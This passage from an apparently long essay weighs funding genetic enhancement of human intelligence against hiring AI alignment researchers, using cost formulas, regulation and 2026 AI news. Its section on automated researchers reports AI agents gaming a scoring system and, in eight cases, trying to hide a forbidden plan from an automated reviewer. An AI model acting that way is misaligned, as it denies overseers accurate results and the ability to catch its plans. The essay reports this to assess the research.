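In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine called polygenic embryo screening "nascent and unproven" and advised against using it clinically. EuroFertile's *Polygenic Embryo Screening (PGT-P)* (2026) reports that every professional body that has reviewed the evidence takes the same view, and that Herasight has screened hundreds of embryos anyway.

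Some doubts concern the scores themselves. A variant can be associated with high IQ without causing it, for instance because parents who carry it also tend to provide more books or better schools. That association doesn't help parents choose between embryos who will grow up in the same home. Comparing siblings removes most of this bias, and scores usually predict less well within families than across the population. Benson-Tilsen's calculation uses the share of "observed variance" a score explains in general, rather than among siblings. If only half of the 11% held up among siblings, the gain would drop from 50 points to about 35. Nucleus's sibling test partly addresses this problem. Benson-Tilsen proposes a better check, in which an independent body of academics would test companies' scores on data the companies had never seen.

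Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the mostly European people in the original data. Herasight's *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening* acknowledges that accuracy falls roughly in proportion to genetic distance. A Nigerian or Indian couple could therefore pay the same price for a smaller gain. Advocates want larger and more varied databases, which would help but take money and time to build.

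A more fundamental problem is that the stronger methods rely on extrapolation. Scores come from people within the normal range, and nobody has observed anyone with a score 10 SDs above average. Variants that each add a fraction of a point in ordinary people might add much less in combination, or cause harm. Benson-Tilsen replies that the effects don't have to stay constant, as long as they don't shrink very sharply above about four SDs. He expects the results to be safe because the variants are common, the resulting abilities would lie within the human range, and parents would also select for health. He admits that neither claim has been "empirically validated" and asks for studies of people at the extremes.

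The point about the human range is reasonable for an IQ of 150, but it doesn't apply to his target of seven SDs, which probably nobody alive has reached. Rafe Kennedy, who gave $7,000 to Benson-Tilsen's organisation, raised a similar worry on its Manifund donation page, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*. He thought the predictions would probably fail if taken to extremes, and that a child could be harmed as a result.

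Variants that raise intelligence might also affect other traits. Benson-Tilsen says the known overlaps are mostly small, and that intelligence is slightly negatively correlated with many mental illnesses, which would make those side effects beneficial. But researchers have studied only some traits, and an overlap too small to matter much for a gain of 5 IQ points could matter a lot for a gain of 50.

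Another reason for caution is that if a genetic change made people more intelligent without any drawback, we might expect natural selection to have spread it already. Benson-Tilsen answers that evolution's selection pressure was limited and that some of the old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more energy was dangerous during a famine, but the extra energy matters little to someone with plenty of food. This is plausible for some variants, but it doesn't show which ones are safe.

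### What the law allows

Embryo selection is legal in the United States, where its providers face little regulation. Britain's fertility regulator doesn't permit clinics to choose embryos by polygenic score. Editing embryos that will become children faces much stronger barriers. Since 2015, Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials of it. China imprisoned He Jiankui for three years after he created the first gene-edited babies in 2018. It is less clear how such rules would apply to a genome that scientists had assembled by selection, without editing genes.

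Public opinion may limit what legislators will permit. In *New cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Benson-Tilsen (writing as TsviBT, 2026) guessed that about 45% of the public supports using this technology to prevent disease and about 30% supports using it to increase intelligence, with the rest opposed. One commenter replied that advocates won't control how governments use the technology once it exists, and that people who regard others as genetically inferior have a long record of atrocities. Another said that even discussing the subject drives people away from the effective altruism movement. Benson-Tilsen agreed that he wouldn't be in charge, but argued that society should work out safeguards early, leave the choices to parents and make the technology cheap enough for everyone. He also suggested an international rule against governments forcing citizens to have children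 with particular traits.

### Who pays for the research?

Investors mainly fund products that companies can sell soon. Nucleus had raised about $32 million by January 2025, from investors including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund. Preventive, a San Francisco company that began work in 2025, announced about $30 million to study embryo editing as a way to prevent inherited disease. Neither sum pays for the step Benson-Tilsen considers the bottleneck in creating exceptionally intelligent people.

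Philanthropic funding is smaller still. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) set aside $2 million to $4 million of the $20 million to $40 million in its 2026 rounds for human self-enhancement, covering ethical questions as well as technical research. Benson-Tilsen was one of the advisers on the choice of recipients, which the fund planned to announce by the end of November. Coefficient Giving's expected commitments to AI safety that year were at least 250 times the amount set aside for self-enhancement.

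Benson-Tilsen's own organisation, the Berkeley Genomics Project, had two people in December 2025, neither a trained biologist or geneticist, according to its appeal *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project*. It had already raised enough to continue and had held a conference with more than 100 attendees. It wanted more money for events, a video editor, and academics who could write safety standards, and it hoped to start laboratory research on chromosome selection. The appeal also warns that regulation blocks much of the field and that the project can do little about this directly.

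In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen asks effective altruists to investigate whether the field deserves substantially more investment. When a commenter pressed him, he went further and said that an extra dollar would do more good spent on enhancement or a global ban on AGI research than on alignment research. He had worked on alignment for about a decade and concluded that more resources would hardly help at present, a view he acknowledges is controversial. His argument for enhancement therefore rests on his pessimism about today's alignment research.

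## Do high company salaries make creating talent the better buy?

A funder who is less pessimistic than Benson-Tilsen about today's researchers needs to compare the cost of creating a researcher with the cost of hiring one. Suppose a programme spends F on developing an enhancement method and c on each of N births. Let p be the chance that the method works, q the share of the children who later choose alignment research, and a the chance that they grow up in time to make a difference. Let k be what each of them achieves, as a multiple of what a hired researcher achieves in five years. Before wages, the cost per effective researcher is

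(F + N·c) / (N·p·q·a·k).

With invented values of F = $1 billion, N = 1,000, c = $100,000 (Benson-Tilsen's very rough price for iterated meiotic selection), p = 0.3, q = 0.05, a = 0.1 and k = 1, the programme costs $1.1 billion and produces an average of 1.5 effective researchers, at about $733 million each.

Hiring a researcher for five years costs $500 million at $100 million a year, but only $2.5 million at $500,000 a year, roughly the top of METR's range. Creating a researcher therefore costs about 1.5 times as much as hiring one at the first salary and 293 times as much at the second. If a were 0.2 instead of 0.1, creating a researcher would cost $367 million, which is less than hiring one at $100 million a year but still far more than hiring one at METR's salaries.

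| Change to the example | Cost per effective researcher |
|---|---|
| None | $733 million |
| a = 0.01 | $7.3 billion |
| a = 0.5 | $147 million |
| q = 0.5 | $73 million |
| k = 10 | $73 million |
| a = 0.5 and q = 0.5 | $15 million |
| a = 0.5, q = 0.5 and k = 10 | $1.5 million |

Because each birth costs another $100,000, spreading the research cost over more births can't bring the cost per effective researcher below c/(p·q·a·k), or $67 million. If a million couples paid for the births themselves, the funder would pay only the $1 billion for research, or about $670,000 per effective researcher. That is the most favourable realistic arrangement for creating researchers, but it requires a mass market for a method that doesn't exist yet.

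The $1 billion is also a guess. An unnamed commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen's essay on the dangers of human intelligence amplification, suggested that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in five to ten years. At the bottom of that range, the original example would cost $200 million per effective researcher. Another commenter guessed that useful enhancement was about 50 years away, but admitted they hadn't looked into it.

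### Companies would bid for enhanced researchers too

The formula leaves out the enhanced researcher's wages. If she were as good as the people Meta pursued in 2025, she would presumably get similar offers. Let W be the cost of paying a researcher for five years and K the cost of creating one. Hiring an existing researcher costs W, while creating and paying an equally good one costs K + W, so creating one always costs K more, however high salaries go. At a salary of $100 million a year, creating a researcher would cost $1.23 billion in total, compared with $500 million for hiring one.

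So step 4 of the argument from salaries, which moves from "too expensive to hire" to "better to create", fails if the people created resemble those already on the market. Creating talent can still be cheaper if the new people accept lower pay, push down everyone's pay, or can do things that nobody alive can do.

If enhanced researchers would do alignment work for $500,000 a year while equally good people demanded $100 million a year, each one would save a funder $497.5 million over five years. But genetic selection for intelligence wouldn't make anyone committed to alignment. Benson-Tilsen assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it to good people would be largely unworkable and ethically fraught. A funder can also already hire some committed people at METR's salaries, so the price to beat for a committed researcher is again $2.5 million over five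 years.

Adding researchers would probably lower everyone's pay only slightly. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 children become AI researchers and join 2,000 people of similar ability, the top of Aaron Sines's estimated range for 2025. If 10% more researchers meant 10% lower pay, a $5 million salary would fall to $4.5 million. A foundation employing 50 such people would save $25 million a year and need 44 years to recover its $1.1 billion. Most of the savings would go to the companies because they employ most of the researchers.

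Pay at the top could fall faster. Ana earned $11 million in the earlier example because nobody else was quite as good. If there were three people like her and two companies that each needed one, competition would cut her pay to about Ben's $1 million. But real companies hire hundreds of researchers, so a few more people like Ana would have much less effect. If the enhanced researchers were better than Ana, they would earn the premium instead of her, and a funder would have to match it.

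### Abilities that nobody can sell

Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement relies on abilities of this last kind. In *Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help*, he asks how the ancient Greeks would have fared if given 15 years to reach the Moon, and suggests that understanding minds well enough to make AGI safe could be harder.

Benson-Tilsen, writing as tsvibt in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, also expects extra intelligence to help safety more than it helps destruction. He argues that building safe AI requires more understanding than building dangerous AI, just as surgery requires more knowledge than cutting someone with a knife. People trying to build AGI can fail many times and learn from it, but he expects the first unsafe AGI to kill everyone. He therefore thinks safety depends more on theory, where intelligence matters most.

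This is a claim about k in the formula. In the original example, an enhanced researcher would have to achieve about 293 times as much as a $500,000 hire to be equally cost-effective, before counting wages. If existing researchers can contribute nothing to a solution, k has no finite value and hiring them is a waste at any salary.

Nobody has met a person with the abilities Benson-Tilsen wants, so any value of k is a guess. Intelligence may also not be enough. *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists patience, humility and the ability to find flaws in one's own reasoning among the qualities alignment needs, and IQ is a poor guide to those. Benson-Tilsen answers that if enough people become extremely intelligent, some will have the other qualities by chance. But if only one in 20 did, the cost per useful researcher would be 20 times as high.

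### Would enhanced people choose alignment?

The assumption that 5% of enhanced children would choose alignment is generous by present standards. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* pointed out that almost no one with an IQ above 145 is doing anything about the risk from AI. With an AI system's help, the commenter estimated that about 7.5 million people have an IQ that high. If 3,000 people work on AI safety and all have an IQ above 145, the share is 0.04%. With q at 0.04%, the original example would cost $92 billion per effective researcher. Even the version with a million births paid for by parents would cost $83 million per effective researcher.

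Enhanced children might choose differently, since they'd grow up hearing much more about AI. The commenter concluded, more gloomily, that intelligence has surprisingly little to do with whether people work on the most important problems.

Some of those children would also work on capabilities. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives reasons why enhancement could increase the danger from AI, although Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't believe all of them. Frontier companies offer money and status, and they might deliberately recruit enhanced people. Many researchers have joined them despite public warnings about the risk, so children who grow up with the same warnings and salaries may well do so too. Extra people may also be more useful in capabilities research than in alignment, because many teams can try ideas in parallel and quickly see what works. An alignment researcher may have to understand a long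 chain of earlier results before she can add anything.

Including this harm changes q in the formula to q − h·r, where r is the share of children who go into capabilities research and h is the harm each of them does relative to the good an alignment researcher does. If 5% choose alignment and 20% choose capabilities, the programme does no net good once h reaches 0.25.

One of the reasons Benson-Tilsen lists is that capabilities research can use many people who are somewhat smarter, while alignment mainly benefits from people who are extremely smart. If so, the embryo selection already on sale, which adds a few IQ points, could speed up capabilities more than alignment, and only much stronger methods would have a chance of doing the reverse.

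He still expects enhancement to reduce the risk overall. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he says that making humanity less intelligent wouldn't make it safer, and concludes that today's level of intelligence is unlikely to be the safest. But less intelligent people might take longer to build dangerous AI, so his premise isn't obviously right. He adds that smarter capabilities researchers would more easily see that they were building something lethal. He also thinks capabilities researchers would find it hard to carry on if many people who were plainly smarter than them all said that nobody should build AGI.

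Events in September 2026 support only part of that. Within days of an Anthropic researcher resigning with a dire warning, the industry's leaders were calling for slower development (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). The four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). So very capable people at these companies can recognise a danger. But some of them had talked about it for years while still building the technology, because they expected a competitor to build it if they stopped, and higher intelligence wouldn't remove that incentive.

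### Would they grow up in time?

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement is "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. A commenter on *New cause area* thought a child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. With five years to develop the method and 20 for the children to grow up, the earliest useful date is about 25 years away. If AGI has the same chance y of arriving in each year, the chance that it hasn't arrived by then is

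a = (1 − y)^25.

The table gives the cost for several values of y, with everything else as in the original example.

| Chance of AGI each year | Even odds of AGI within | Chance that the children are in time | Cost per effective researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 years | 0.4% | $19 billion |
| 10% | 7 years | 7% | $1.0 billion |
| 5% | 14 years | 28% | $264 million |
| 2% | 34 years | 60% | $122 million |

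Benson-Tilsen uses 5% and 10% as illustrations and calls 10% extremely aggressive. Some people expect AGI sooner than that. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* expected it in five to 20 years and described that as definitely longer than the timelines Altman and Amodei discuss. Under the slowest forecast in the table, creating a researcher costs less, before wages, than hiring one at $100 million a year, but nearly 50 times as much as hiring one at $500,000 a year.

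Benson-Tilsen doubts short timelines mainly because today's AI systems got most of their abilities by copying knowledge that people had already produced. He thinks they remain far behind people at learning from few examples and at forming good new concepts. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* describes AI systems as having produced a decade's worth of progress in mathematics within months. This makes his view harder to maintain and counts against the slower forecasts, although the same systems might still do poorly on vaguer problems, where answers are harder to check.

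He also values enhancement by the risk it removes. Suppose enhancement would make the world safe in 50 years, and extra funding brings that forward to 40. The gain is the chance that AGI would have arrived in the decade between. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, that's 0.95^40 − 0.95^50, or about 5 percentage points; at 10% a year, it's about 1. Even one percentage point less risk of extinction would be cheap at $1 billion. But the calculation assumes that enhanced people would make the world safe. If they had only a one in ten chance of doing so, the gains would shrink to about 0.5 and 0.1 points.

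### How much time could a slowdown add?

If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, a ten-year halt to AI development would raise the children's chance of being in time from 7% to 21%, and a 20-year halt to 59%. Benson-Tilsen compares pausing without a longer-term plan to bailing out a boat without patching its hull, and he sees enhancement as a way to use a halt.

The delays companies have announced are much shorter. On 30 November 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic would postpone pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller experiments would continue. Even if every company stopped all AI research for six weeks, the children's chance at 10% a year would rise only from 7.2% to 7.3%. Amodei asked for federal legislation, and OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter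 than people AI systems could become. Neither proposal was law, though either could eventually matter far more than a six-week delay.

Governments have agreed to talk and to monitor, but not to stop. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The two leaders didn't put this in their written statements, and Trump said he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

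According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies sets deadlines for hiring auditors and adopting internal controls. In an international declaration, Canada, five other countries and ten AI companies promise testing, early warnings and emergency shutdowns, but the United States and China haven't signed it. None of these agreements provides anything close to the decades that enhancement needs. Huamani and Chan name competition, profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles even to a coordinated slowdown.

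A halt would probably make existing researchers cheaper to hire as well. Companies that couldn't train larger models would have less use for capabilities researchers, and might cut their pay or give them other work. Anthropic has already moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance during its delay, and is transferring more than 100 other employees. So if a halt lasted long enough for enhanced children to grow up, alignment organizations could recruit many more adults in the meantime, and the nine-figure offers of 2025 would be a poor guide to what they'd cost.

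### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI systems could add to the supply of alignment research much sooner than a new generation of researchers could. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on ten problems that researchers can already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained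 a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome on several tests. A method that failed to improve the result on any one test scored zero overall, and one that damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

Each problem also had one test that the agents never saw. The leading method did better than the untrained model on all ten of these hidden tests, and the methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

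For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not change their results. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips used for training, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128. The human researchers earned $150 an hour, so eight hours of one person's work cost $1,200.

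The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents could test and revise about 150 methods per problem, while the people had to submit an idea without trying it. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the chosen method is. Researchers at frontier companies, with more time and more reason to try hard, might have had better ideas.

A second experiment was closer to commercial practice. A slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it brought that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The score comes from an automated audit of the same ten problems, so it doesn't measure alignment in general.

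The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of 1,601 proposals, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to hide a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. Chen and colleagues caught these attempts, but note that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A more determined system might manipulate its own evaluation without anyone noticing.

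The paper was originally titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes the results as "early positive signals" and says nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training. Anthropic also sells the models used as agents, so an independent replication would be useful.

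All ten problems have tests that can show whether a method works, and Yudkowsky thinks the hardest parts of alignment lack such tests. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a way to progress from testable problems to the harder ones. Automated researchers could first do experiments that people can easily check, including experiments on better ways of checking research. People could then use those methods to judge harder work. This could fail if the AI systems were secretly working against their developers, and Benson-Tilsen would doubt that experiments on present systems reveal much about AGI.

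### Would automation make the best people cheaper?

Suppose an alignment project takes 100 hours, of which a researcher spends 80 running experiments and 20 choosing the question and checking the results. If agents take over the 80 hours at negligible cost, she can finish five projects in the time she used to spend on one. If plenty of other projects are worth doing, she becomes about five times as valuable to her employer. If the amount of work is fixed, the employer needs only a fifth as many researchers, and pay will probably fall.

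Wen and colleagues say they have far more promising research directions than people to pursue them, so the first outcome seems more likely for now, at least for people who are good at choosing questions and judging answers. Frontier companies could use the same skills to direct agents that do capabilities research, which would push pay up further. People who mainly carry out experiments have more reason to worry, because an agent running all year at $4 an hour costs about $35,000, less than a tenth of the middle of METR's salary range, although it also needs chips and someone to check its work.

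Human ideas didn't help the agents, which suggests that even choosing a method may soon be worth little on problems with good tests. People still had to decide which failures mattered and build tests for them. If the scarce skill becomes noticing failures that nobody has thought to measure, a funder might reasonably pay much more than $500,000 for someone exceptionally good at it and use cheap agents for much of the rest of the work.

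Automation also affects the value of enhanced researchers, who would compete with the AI systems available in 25 years. If those systems can do alignment research as well as the best people, k will be close to zero. Enhanced researchers would be most useful if AI progress had stalled or governments had stopped it. That makes a and k hard to estimate separately, because the futures in which enhanced children have time to grow up are also the ones in which they'd face the least competition from AI. A funder who expects such a future has a better case for enhancement than the original example suggests, but that case depends on a forecast about AI, not on what Meta paid in 2025.
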